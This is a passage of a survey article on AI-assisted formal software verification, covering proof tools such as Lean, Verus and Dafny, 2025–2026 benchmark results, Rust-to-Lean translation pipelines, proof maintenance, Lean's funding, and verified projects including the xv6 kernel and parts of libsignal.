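Verus checks programs written in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Like Dafny, it passes the verification conditions to an SMT solver. If the solver can't prove a condition, the programmer adds an intermediate claim or a lemma as a hint. Users of Lean, Rocq and Isabelle have to supply the proof itself. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, illustrates the difference with the same search program in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The Dafny and Verus versions include hints in the code that have no effect when it runs, while the Lean version uses a script of tactics to guide the proof.

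Proof assistants and automatic solvers overlap, since Lean has automatic tactics such as "omega" and Isabelle can call outside solvers. But solvers work best on formulas about arithmetic, arrays and similar data. They become less predictable when a formula contains many "for all" or "there exists" statements, and they usually need help with induction. Proof assistants can express almost any mathematics, which makes them suitable for verifying a compiler or an operating-system kernel, where the specification may need a large theory of its own.

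Proof assistants also require trust in less software. They check proofs with a small kernel, while a Dafny proof normally depends on two large programs, the solver and the software that generates the formulas. But if the original program is in another language, its translation into the proof assistant must also be trusted.

In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe Rust-Prover, a tool that works this way. Made by their company, Asymptotic, it translates Rust programs into Lean. In the translation, every arithmetic operation returns either a number or a failure, so the proof has to rule out any overflow that would stop the program. To test the translator, they ran 19,555 test cases from 105 programs in both languages and got the same output every time. This is good evidence that the translator is correct, but testing can't rule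 out errors in cases that weren't tested.

One program in the benchmark reverses the digits of a 32-bit number. Its loop repeatedly moves the last digit of one variable to the end of another, so 123 produces the pairs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant is that moving the remaining digits from the current pair would give the right answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose model, found this invariant and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in roughly two minutes. It had no access to the benchmark's proof, which uses essentially the same invariant.

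### The 2025 vericoding benchmark

Benchmarks for verified code set different tasks, as a comparison in *P³* (2026) shows, so their scores are not interchangeable. DafnyBench supplies the program and the specification, and the model writes only the proof. The vericoding benchmark supplies only the specification, so the model has to write both the code and the proof. Verina and CLEVER, two collections of short Lean tasks, can also require the model to write the specification.

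*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries. It tests nine general-purpose models without special training. On most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
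|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The often-quoted figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last column, so no single model achieved them. They also overstate how often a model solved the intended problem, because a manual check of successful solutions found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were badly translated.

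Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because it distinguishes mathematical integers from machine integers, so proofs have to deal with overflow. For Lean, they point to the models' training, which had concentrated on mathematics rather than code. The models also saw the state of a proof only after each of their five attempts, whereas a person writing Lean sees it continuously. The low Lean score therefore reflected the 2025 models and set-up as well as the language.

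In June 2024, the best result on DafnyBench, a set of 782 tasks, was 68%, by Claude Opus 3. Bursuc and colleagues raised it to 96%, again counting a task as solved if any model solved it. It is fairer to compare the 68% with the 89% reached by their best single model, Claude Opus 4.1.

### Short programs in 2026

When the Verina benchmark of 189 Lean tasks came out in 2025, the best model solved 4.9% of its proof tasks on the first attempt. In late 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that their system, EasyProver, had resolved all 189. EasyProver runs Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model, as a group of agents that delegate lemmas to each other. A task counts as resolved if the system proves either the statement or its negation. A disproof exposes a faulty task but doesn't verify a program. An earlier system,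 Harmonic's Aristotle, had resolved 183 tasks, proving 160 and disproving 23.

EasyProver did about as well on NTP4VC, a set of 600 verification conditions from existing verification projects. It proved 588 and disproved 9, whereas specialised provers in an earlier study had proved at most 3%. On CLEVER, it resolved 113 of the 143 tasks that worked in its version of Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) had to correct some of CLEVER's problems.

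VeriContest, published in May 2026, consists of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with an expert-reviewed specification and a proof in Verus. Given the code and the specification, and one attempt at each problem, GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable Verus proof for 13.95% of them. A few months later, Serbanuta and colleagues turned all the problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The run took 35 hours and cost $1,792. Half of the proofs took less than 3.4 minutes, and the most expensive cost $5.67.

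These results are not directly comparable, since Opus could check and revise its proofs many times and was working in Lean. Asymptotic was also evaluating its own product. But Serbanuta and colleagues repeated the benchmark's original Verus test with Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest proofs, and the model failed on only one. This suggests the change of language explains little of the improvement.

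Small models have improved quickly too. In a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none at any setting. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort, for about 50 cents each. In another run over the whole benchmark, a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, tried every theorem first, and Opus tried only those Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems, and the recorded cost fell to $643.

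Ganguly and colleagues had less success with similar material. They built a collection called AEGIS from problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. An AI agent wrote Rust solutions, a program translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about them. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%). It proved 84.1% of statements about edge cases, such as an empty list, but only 31.0% of explicit contracts.

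One system proved every VeriContest problem and EasyProver proved about half of its problems, although both sets were competition problems that the same translator had turned into Lean. EasyProver had an older model and less time, but time alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since nine in ten of the VeriContest proofs took under nine minutes. The statements probably matter more. Each VeriContest problem already had a Verus proof, so its specification was provable. AEGIS filters out statements for which random testing finds a counterexample, but false ones can get through, and some of the 943 that EasyProver did not prove may have no proof. EasyProver's 52.7% success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of true statements it could prove.

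AEGIS shows how much proof work ordinary loops require. One 67-line program sorts the entries at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. The theorem states only that the program finishes without failure and returns a list of the original length. The program's translation has six loops, and for each one the agent had to prove that no list changes length unexpectedly and no index goes out of range. The finished proof file has 336 lines and doesn't prove that the output is sorted. EasyProver couldn't prove that a version of merge sort with eight loops always finishes without failure.

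### Why whole repositories are harder

Real software consists of many functions spread over many files. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects on compilers, programming languages, cryptographic circuits and similar subjects. To understand and prove one of these theorems, a model needs on average about 38 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in the project, including those referenced indirectly, compared with three for a Verina task. For half of the theorems, the longest chain of references has at least five links.

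Finding the relevant definitions and lemmas is only part of the difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the original test, solved 34.8% of the tasks when it received the whole project, or as much of it as would fit. When Xin and colleagues gave it just the relevant definitions and lemmas, its score rose only to 41.0%. Project size made more difference. In the whole-project condition, Gemini solved 43.7% of the tasks from 21 ordinary projects but 10.9% of those from the two largest.

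Newer models do far better, at least on the easier part of the benchmark. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested several on a subset of 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 in an ordinary coding tool with no special support for Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 93 to 100 with Lwin's framework, which adds search tools and a separate reviewer. Under a stricter rule that allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, the best configuration scored 96, because some projects contain lemmas that rest on unproved placeholders or additional axioms.

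In this subset, however, the model can see every lemma before the theorem in the same file, including those the original proof used. Without this help, Gemini's score on the subset had dropped from 65% to 41%. Lwin did not run the full set of 500, so a perfect score here doesn't mean the models have mastered the largest projects.

Each VeriSoftBench task is a single proof in a project that people have already organised. In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to write the functions for a whole repository and prove that they meet their specifications. The benchmark has 43 repositories and 2,705 specifications, and a repository counts as complete only if the agent proves all its specifications. GPT-5.5, at its highest tested setting, completed 27 repositories within the 90-minute limit, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. Stronger models have since come out, so these scores may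 already be lower than what AI can achieve.

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications and completed 27 repositories. If its failures had been scattered at random, it would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of completing a repository with 63 specifications, the average number, so the failures are strongly clustered. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a repository typically depend on the same few missing invariants.

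One of their smaller examples is a bank ledger, where a new account must start with a balance of zero. Suppose an agent stores the accounts in a list, and two further specifications require that closing an account removes it and that the bank's total equals the sum of its customers' balances. Proving either of these two requires the invariant that no account appears twice, and every function that changes the list has to preserve it. An agent that proves each specification separately may never state this invariant. If it later changes how it stores the accounts, it can break proofs in several files.

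The successful runs show the value of planning for this. In the typical completed repository, lemmas that the agent wrote for itself made up more than 70% of the proof text, and nearly all completed repositories used at least one such lemma for several specifications. Agents usually settled on their code early and spent the remaining time on proofs. When they got stuck on a proof, they kept working on it instead of changing the code to make it easier to verify.

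The agents sometimes chose from the start to write code that was easier to verify. In five runs, an agent replaced a complicated reference algorithm with a simpler one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to verify the original. Ye and colleagues confirmed that the replacements were correct, but they were less efficient, which the specifications allowed. Someone who needs a fast program has to include a speed requirement in the specification or supply the algorithm.

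Agents can also write much longer proofs if people help organise the work. Lwin used GPT-6 Astra to complete a proof about the calculus of constructions, a formal language that Rocq and Lean build on. The proof spans 233 files and about 28,600 lines, and an independent kernel accepted it. An operator restarted the work from checkpoints and gave strategic guidance, so the proof is mainly evidence of what an AI system can do with human help.

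## What is missing from proof tools such as Lean?

An AI system that could prove every true lemma would still need other tools to verify real software. Somebody has to translate the program into the proof assistant, define the concepts in the theorem, and keep the proof valid as the program changes. Lean's tools for these tasks are incomplete, partly because mathematicians built most of its libraries. AI provers can fill some gaps by writing the missing lemmas. Other gaps remain because developers of different projects disagree about definitions, or because nobody has committed to funding maintenance.

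### Libraries and language definitions

Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems, according to *Lean* (De Moura, 2026). These help with verifying a cipher, because ciphers rest on algebra, but Mathlib doesn't define the files or network connections needed to verify a file server. CSLib, an attempt to build a similar library for computer science, dates only from August 2025, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Lean's standard library is also unfinished. In the six months from September 2026, the Lean FRO plans to fix long-standing problems with basic data types, add missing components and offer better alternatives to the old input and output modules.

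A theorem about a C program also needs a formal semantics of C. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an essay from a company that specialises in verification, complains that there are dozens of incompatible ones. Suppose one team verifies a file parser and treats memory as one long row of bytes, while another verifies a compression library and treats memory as separate blocks. Both theorems can be correct, but nobody can combine them into a theorem about a program that uses both components until someone proves that the two models of memory agree. Galois wants every major language to have one semantics that everybody extends. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that Amazon is building Strata, a Lean framework for defining the semantics of programming languages. Strata should make new definitions easier to write,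 but the people writing them will still have to agree on which one to use.

Sail is a language for describing what each instruction does in the processor, the layer below the programming language. Its tools turn these descriptions into definitions for several proof assistants. The descriptions cover the results of instructions but not how long they take, so a proof based on them can't rule out timing leaks.

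### Translating Rust into Lean

Rust is easier to translate into Lean than C is, because Rust's compiler enforces strict rules about memory. While one part of a program can change a piece of data, no other part may read or change it. Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean, relies on this rule. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* gives the example of a function that overwrites an array of 256 numbers. In the Lean version, the function takes an array and returns a new one, or reports a failure. There is no need to prove that only one pointer leads to the array, which is a large part of the work in verifying C.

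However, Aeneas can translate only part of the language. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, ran into several limits:

- It doesn't handle "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer rather than the compiler is responsible for memory safety.
- It can't directly translate a generic function, written once for many types of number. Someone has to choose a type first.
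- It can't translate calls to outside packages, because Charon, the program that prepares the code for Aeneas, sees only the project's own code.
- It turns each "while" loop into a recursive function, and someone has to show that it terminates.

Hax, an alternative to Aeneas, handles some code that Aeneas rejects, but its Lean output is still under development. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found cases where Hax's translation differed in meaning from the original Rust, so they used Hax only for simple functions with bounded loops. Mistranslating code is worse than rejecting it because a mistranslation can lead to a valid proof about the wrong program.

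Fast cryptographic code also uses special processor instructions that Aeneas can't analyze. Microsoft Research writes short Lean specifications for some of these instructions, which people review. Its proofs that the surrounding Rust code is correct rely on these specifications being right, so the specifications are part of the trusted base.

### A pipeline for cryptographic code

Klaus and colleagues at the company Runtime Verification applied Aeneas and Hax to parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero. Both are open-source projects for zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short cryptographic certificate that it ran correctly. Others can check the certificate without rerunning the program. A mistake in the underlying arithmetic could make every certificate worthless. The Ethereum Foundation paid for the work, which covered eight targets, including arithmetic in finite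 number systems and a check that an entry belongs to a data set. For one target, the listed result is only a translation into Lean, with no theorem.

One function calculates how many times to halve a table of numbers in the next round. Sizes are given as exponents of 2, so a table of size 10 has 2^10 = 1,024 entries. The function returns the smallest of three numbers: the maximum number of halvings per round, the number needed to reach the final size, and the number needed to reach the size at which the next input joins. If the table has size 10, the maximum is 4, the final size is 3, and the next input joins at size 8, the three numbers are 4, 7 and 2, so the function returns 2.

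Klaus and colleagues stated six theorems about the Hax translation of this function. Logical Intelligence's prover Aleph proved two of them in February 2026, showing that the result never exceeds the maximum and never exceeds the distance to the final size. To prove the bound by the maximum, Aleph wrote a general lemma that if a sequence of steps succeeds, its first step succeeded with some value and the remaining steps succeeded on that value. It used this lemma to remove the failure checks one by one until only the choice of the smaller number was left. The theorem about the distance needs the assumption that the table is larger than its final size, because otherwise the subtraction could fail. As printed, it also covers only rounds with no further input to come, although the English description has no such restriction.

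The other four theorems were still unproved in the public Hax repository in May. For the Aeneas translation of the same function, Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* lists six theorems whose proofs have no gaps. Those proofs can't be copied unchanged to the Hax version, because the two tools translate the Rust function into different Lean functions.

People did most of the work on another target, a single halving step. It takes two values of a polynomial, lo = f(x) and hi = f(−x), and a random number β, and calculates

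(lo + hi + β · (lo − hi) · x⁻¹) · 2⁻¹ mod p

where p is a prime number. To see what this does, separate the even and odd powers in the polynomial, so that f(x) = e(x²) + x · o(x²). Then lo + hi is 2e(x²), and (lo − hi) · x⁻¹ is 2o(x²). The formula therefore gives e(x²) + β · o(x²), which is the value at x² of a polynomial with about half as many coefficients. ArkLib, a Lean library for this kind of cryptography, defines the operation in general mathematical terms. Klaus and colleagues proved that the Rust code matches the definition, and that none of its 13 arithmetic operations overflows as long as p² fits into 64 bits.

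The original Plonky3 function was generic, so they first rewrote its mathematical core for 64-bit numbers. They say the new version is equivalent to the production code, but no Lean theorem proves this, so readers have to trust the rewrite.

In work on two theorems and some informal trials, the AI provers reportedly did well on branches, simple inequalities and routine clean-up of translated code. People wrote the specifications, found the loop invariants, chose the Mathlib lemmas for harder algebra, and decided which axioms should describe code outside the project. This evidence is limited, and the part about loop invariants is dated, because a few months later Claude Opus 5.5 was finding them for VeriContest programs without help.

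The most tedious problem was getting the tools and libraries to work together. Aeneas, Hax, Mathlib and two cryptographic libraries each required a particular version of Lean, and at first no project could import all the parts it needed. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports 12 Lean releases in 2025, so such mismatches arise easily. The maintainers had to coordinate their upgrades, and even then the Hax work settled on version 4.26 and the Aeneas work on 4.28. Two libraries had also given different lemmas the same name, so a file could not import both libraries until Klaus and colleagues fixed the clash.

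Runtime Verification now offers this kind of work commercially. A typical pilot project takes two engineers four to eight weeks, and the first pilot usually covers a single function or a small module.

### Why a harmless change breaks a proof

A specification describes what a program does, but its proof usually also depends on how somebody wrote the program. Take the function "larger" from the first section. A programmer might move its body into a helper function:

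```
def pick (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a

def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  pick a b
```

The function returns the same results as before, and the theorem is still true. But the proof starts with "unfold larger", which now produces only "pick a b". Lean reports an error at the next command, "split", because there is no "if" to split. Changing the first command to "unfold larger pick" repairs the proof. If the programmer had instead negated the condition and swapped the two branches, the old proof would still work, because there would still be an "if" to split and "omega" could prove both cases.

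Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often a proof stops working when its program is refactored. They used a fixed set of rules to make small, behaviour-preserving changes to programs from 185 Verina tasks. They kept a changed program only if Lean could prove, in a separate file, that it gave the same result as the original for every input, which left 458 programs. They then checked the old proof against each one, leaving the proof and the specification unchanged.

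The proofs came from Verina, which included them for 46 of the easier tasks, and from three specialised AI provers, which had each solved between 26 and 31 tasks.

| Change to the program | Supplied proofs that survived | AI proofs that survived (range over three provers) |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a name before returning it | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 2% | 10–25% |
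| Move one branch into a helper function | 18% | 20–25% |
| Swap operands, such as x + y to y + x | 18% | 55–61% |
| Negate a condition and swap its branches | 67% | 88–100% |

Each prover had solved a different set of tasks, so the columns aren't directly comparable. On the 21 to 25 tasks that had both a supplied proof and a proof from a given prover, the AI proofs survived more often, by 16 to 20 percentage points overall. But Verina supplied its proofs to show that the tasks were solvable, and 45 of the 46 begin by unfolding the function, a step that a helper function disrupts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI proofs are sturdier than a careful engineer's.

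Some AI proofs dealt with the helper function by first stating that it equals its original body. Lean can confirm this equation by calculation even after the body has moved. When the body was moved, proofs of this kind still worked at least once in all six tasks where they occurred, compared with 6 of 31 tasks for other proofs. When the change altered the body itself, for instance by swapping operands, they failed in all three tasks where they occurred, while proofs that simplified the program into a standard form still worked in 17 of 19. The samples are small, but they suggest that no single style of proof works after every kind of change.

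Most of the broken proofs were easy to repair. Mandiga and Li repaired 109 of 139 failures caused by a new helper function by adding the function's name to an existing command, as in the example above. So a low survival rate does not necessarily mean that proofs take a lot of work to maintain, at least for short programs and mechanical changes. The experiment did not test changes to the algorithm or to how data is stored, which can invalidate the invariants themselves. It also used fairly small provers, none of which solved more than 17% of Verina in five attempts, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

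Updates to the prover can also break a proof, even if the program stays the same. Quentin Ochem of AdaCore, a company that sells verification tools, proved some code for moving data in memory. He wrote it in SPARK, a language whose tools use automatic solvers much as Dafny's do. About seven years later, the code was still correct, but the latest version of the prover could no longer prove it because its search methods had changed (Ochem, 2026, *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*). The repair was routine and involved finding the checks that failed, allowing more time, and adding intermediate claims where necessary. Ochem expected it to take several days and had put it off for years.

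An AI agent made the repair in about an hour, after some discussion of the general strategy. It then reduced the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. This is a single case, reported by a company with a product to sell. The conditions were also favourable, since the code already contained the specification and many of the intermediate claims. Still, such repairs suit AI agents very well, because the theorem is known to be true, an old proof shows roughly why, and the prover identifies the steps that fail.

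Microsoft Research also uses agents to repair proofs after programmers reorganise their code. It points out that a broken proof may be a sign of a real bug.

### Moving proofs and checking large ones

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle have different logical foundations, libraries and proof languages, so a Lean project can't simply import the Isabelle proof of seL4 or the Rocq proof of the C compiler CompCert. Usually someone has to restate the definitions and prove the theorems again.

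AI makes this much less of an obstacle, because an existing proof in one system is a detailed plan for a proof in another. For example, the *CatCrypt* library (Spitters, 2026) contains security proofs in Lean for 172 cryptographic protocols and constructions. Some of these proofs came from Rocq and from EasyCrypt, a proof tool for cryptography. However, a port can get the definitions wrong. If the Lean definition of "secure" differs slightly from the original, the new theorem may be valid but mean something different.

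Very large proofs are also a problem for Lean. Before the kernel can check a proof, Lean has to run the proof's tactics and fill in details that the author left out. For example, if a proof adds two matrices, Lean has to search for the definition of addition that applies. Each search is quick, but a large library needs an enormous number of them. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* lists million-line proofs as one of the organisation's targets, and the Fermat proof is already well past that size. The Lean FRO is working on storing search results for reuse, and reports that a prototype saves significant time across Mathlib. It also plans to let users build a project without the kernel check and run that check later.

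Better AI models won't remove this delay, because AI systems find proofs by running the prover over and over. In Ochem's sessions, most of the time was spent running the prover rather than the AI model.

### Interfaces for people and AI agents

Beginners have to install a proof assistant, set up an editor and learn an unfamiliar language before they can prove anything. They also take a security risk, because opening a Lean file can run arbitrary code. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a website that runs Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and two other proof assistants in the browser. Each comes with the same ten example programs, so users can compare how the systems express the same requirement, and an AI assistant explains the current proof goals. The site is for learning rather than large projects, since each proof has to fit in one document and the Lean version doesn't include Mathlib. The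 paper reports only informal use by one doctoral student, with no systematic evaluation yet.

AI agents need different proof tools from people. In 2025 Mike Dodds used Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, to formalise one of his old research papers in Lean. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent became noticeably better at proving theorems when he installed lean-mcp-lsp. The tool let the agent look up the state of a proof, search the code and try out short fragments, instead of rebuilding a file and reading the errors. Dodds suggests that tools for agents should be stricter than tools for people and give more detail about failures, since an agent can read far more output.

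The Lean FRO has drawn similar conclusions. It is turning lean-beam, its interface for agents, into a product that comes with Lean, and wants automatic tactics to fail quickly and give a reason. It has decided not to build a debugger for now, because agents are already good at finding bugs without one.

Dodds still thought the work had taken longer with the agent than it would have by hand. Redefining a basic concept affected many proofs at once, and the agent often got stuck on such changes. Occasionally it misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on those comments. Noticing this took an experienced person. Current models are much stronger, but few people can do this kind of supervision. De Moura counts more than 250,000 Lean installations, but many belong to students and mathematicians.

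### What better provers can't fix

AI systems now build some of the missing tools. For Hex, a family of Lean libraries for computer algebra, people at the Lean FRO write the specifications, and AI agents write both the programs and the proofs. The organisation describes the results as competitive with the best unverified software. Nagashima used several AI models to help implement ProofStudio, which would otherwise have been a lot of work for one researcher.

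AI should make missing lemmas, outdated proofs and ports from other provers much less of a problem, since the prover can check each result. A missing translator or language semantics is harder to fix. An AI system can write one, but no proof can show that it matches what actual compilers and processors do. People have to test and review it, because a mistake could undermine every theorem that depends on it.

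AI could even make incompatibility worse. If any team can use it to generate its own semantics of C in a week, there may soon be hundreds instead of dozens. Choosing one and updating it for new versions of the language takes long-term funding and an organisation that other projects trust. Maintaining Lean's release schedule and standard library takes the same. The maintainers in the cryptography project solved their version problem by talking to each other, and they would have needed to do so even with a stronger prover.

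### Who pays for Lean

The Lean FRO has 20 engineers and depends on donations. Its founders set it up in 2023 to run for five years, after which it is due to become a permanent foundation like those behind Linux and Rust, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). De Moura told the Simons Foundation that without donations, Lean would be "impossible to run" at the quality users now expect.

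Simons Foundation International gave the Lean FRO $5 million at the start. In 2025 the investor Alex Gerko gave $10 million, split equally between the Lean FRO and Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, each $5 million would pay a team of 20 for about one year. In April 2026 Miranda wrote that the organisation was "fighting to stay funded". Three months later, Amazon promised long-term support and called it the largest donation in the organisation's history. Computer Weekly doesn't give the amount, but Amazon's description implies more than $5 million.

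Amazon employs de Moura and uses Lean in its own products, but it wants an independent organisation to develop the language. It argues that customers, auditors and regulators will trust a proof more readily if they can inspect the tools behind it. The organisation may find it hard to stay independent if one company provides most of its money.

Companies that depend on Lean have raised far more for themselves. Axiom Math raised $200 million in March 2026, according to UA.News. Its competitor Harmonic announced its first donation to the Lean FRO, of $300,000, in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI committed $15 million to help mathematicians adapt to AI, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). The money is for workshops, conferences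 and shared standards, and the announcement does not mention any for maintaining Lean.

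## What real software has been verified with AI, and at what cost?

Verifying a substantial program used to take years of expert labour. In 2026, people working with AI agents verified an operating-system kernel in 102 days, central parts of the Signal messenger's encryption code in four weeks, and a widely used cryptographic library in less than half a day. Another project covered parts of 123 open-source libraries. But the theorems differ greatly, as does the work people did before or alongside the AI.

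### The cost before AI

The usual points of comparison are the seL4 kernel and CompCert, a C compiler. Kleppmann's figures for seL4, given in the first section, are 20 person-years of work and 23 lines of proof for every line of C. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports this as "twenty years", which confuses labour with elapsed time, since a team of ten would do 20 person-years of work in two years. It also gives six years for CompCert, which are probably person-years too.

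CompCert translates C programs into machine code, and its central theorem is that the machine code behaves as the C program should. An optimising compiler rearranges programs to make them faster, and a mistake in doing so can put a bug into a correct program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale verification because it is a realistic compiler.

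According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. The ratio is lower than seL4's, probably in part because CompCert's developers wrote the compiler in the proof assistant, while the seL4 team had to reason about C code that changes memory in place.

AI agents have since ported CompCert from Rocq to Lean. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that this took six weeks with several coding agents working in parallel. Because the agents started from a finished proof, the six weeks can't be fairly compared with the original effort.

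Theorem, a verification company, used AI models for another port, translating the 1,276 statements in *Logical Foundations*, a Rocq textbook, into Lean and proving the translations faithful. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that the models handled 97% of the statements on their own. People then solved six very hard ones in about two days, and the models finished the rest. By Theorem's own estimate, people working alone would have needed three person-months for the translation and two and a half person-years for the verification. That would be about 300 times as much labour, though the two days don't include building the system.

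### The xv6 kernel

Xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Unlike seL4, it was not built to be verified. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe how they proved the xv6 kernel correct with help from Claude Code.

The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, which compile to 8,725 instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the compiled instructions, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs. The original seL4 proof was about the C code and relied on the compiler being correct.

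The theorem covers a computer that starts switched off, with the compiled kernel and a given disk image. It states that the kernel's invariants hold throughout every possible run on eight processor cores, including runs in which the power fails. This implies, among other things, that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory and that the file system stays consistent after a power failure.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also verified a few small programs and the shell, which reads the user's commands. This let them prove that if the user types "echo hello world", the system can display only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program.

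Much of the difficulty comes from the eight cores. Suppose two of them run the C instruction count++, which adds one to a shared counter that stands at 5. Each core loads the value, adds one and stores the result. These six steps can happen in 20 orders, and only two give the right answer, 7. In the other 18, both cores load 5 and store 6. If all eight cores run this one line of C, the steps can happen in about 3.7 × 10^17 orders.

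Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time. To avoid checking all the orders, the proof uses concurrent separation logic, in which each piece of code must own the memory it touches. The statement

count ↦ v

means that the counter holds the value v and that nobody else may read or change it. While the lock is free, it owns this statement. A core that acquires the lock receives the statement, and has to give it back when it releases the lock. In between, the proof can go through the three steps as if the other cores didn't exist. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compare this to Rust's memory rules.

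A general theorem then combines the proofs for individual functions into a proof about the whole machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to adapt the method to hardware, where an interrupt can divert the processor between any two instructions. They call the resulting framework MachCSL. It uses the official Sail model of RISC-V for the processor, to which they added their own models of the shared memory, the disk and other devices.

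The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system makes progress, so a kernel that froze at start-up would also satisfy it. xv6 does print its output when run in an emulator, but that is a test rather than a proof. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that processes keep their data secret from each other. Like any such result, it depends on the models of the processor and memory, and Rocq's checker, being correct.

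The project took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem, including the development of MachCSL. The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The agents wrote most of it, and nobody had to read it because Rocq checks it. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich set out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate layers and specifications. Together, their prompts were about three times as long as the paper.

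Even if both researchers had worked on the project every day, they would have spent 204 person-days and verified about 33 lines of code per person-day, compared with about two for the seL4 team. AI doesn't account for the whole difference, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich could build on the Sail model and on Iris, a mature library for separation logic, neither of which existed in 2009. They are also leading experts on operating systems, and a less experienced team might have needed far more time to design the layers.

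The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed the kernel. It also uncovered one in the Sail model of RISC-V and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean. Kaashoek and Zeldovich fixed the xv6 bugs and made a few minor changes, such as disabling some unsafe code that students use for debugging, but otherwise verified xv6 as it was.

### Parts of 123 open-source libraries

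In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem reported a study that covered many more programs but proved less about each one. Developers often test a library by fuzzing it, which means feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. For this they write a small test program that passes the data to one of the library's functions, its entry point. Claude turned existing tests of this kind into specifications of roughly the form

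for every input d that meets the stated conditions, running the test on d does not crash

and then tried to prove them. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, it succeeded for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs concern compiled RISC-V code, as with xv6, and Rocq checked them.

Starting from fuzz tests spared the team from writing a specification for each library by hand, because people had already decided which functions to test and what a valid call looks like. But the absence of crashes is a weak property, since even a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would have it.

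The study still found hundreds of bugs, including some that years of testing had missed. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers normally use much smaller inputs because they can try more of them per second. Another bug could make a decompression program write outside its allotted memory, and a third was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude also repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

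One of the reported bugs let a program get around a restriction on loading files. This kind of bug doesn't normally cause a crash, so a fuzz test can catch it only if a developer has added a check that stops the program when the restriction fails.

The proofs apply to programs that run one task at a time, have all their libraries built in, and run on a simplified model of Linux. Most software on phones and servers doesn't fit this description, and most of it runs on other processors. РБК-Украина gives no figures for time, cost or human labour, so the study is better evidence of how widely the method applies than of the resources it requires.

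### Signal's encryption code

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, together with a proof about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in Signal. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof covers parts of the library including PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so an attacker who steals one key can read only a limited part of it.

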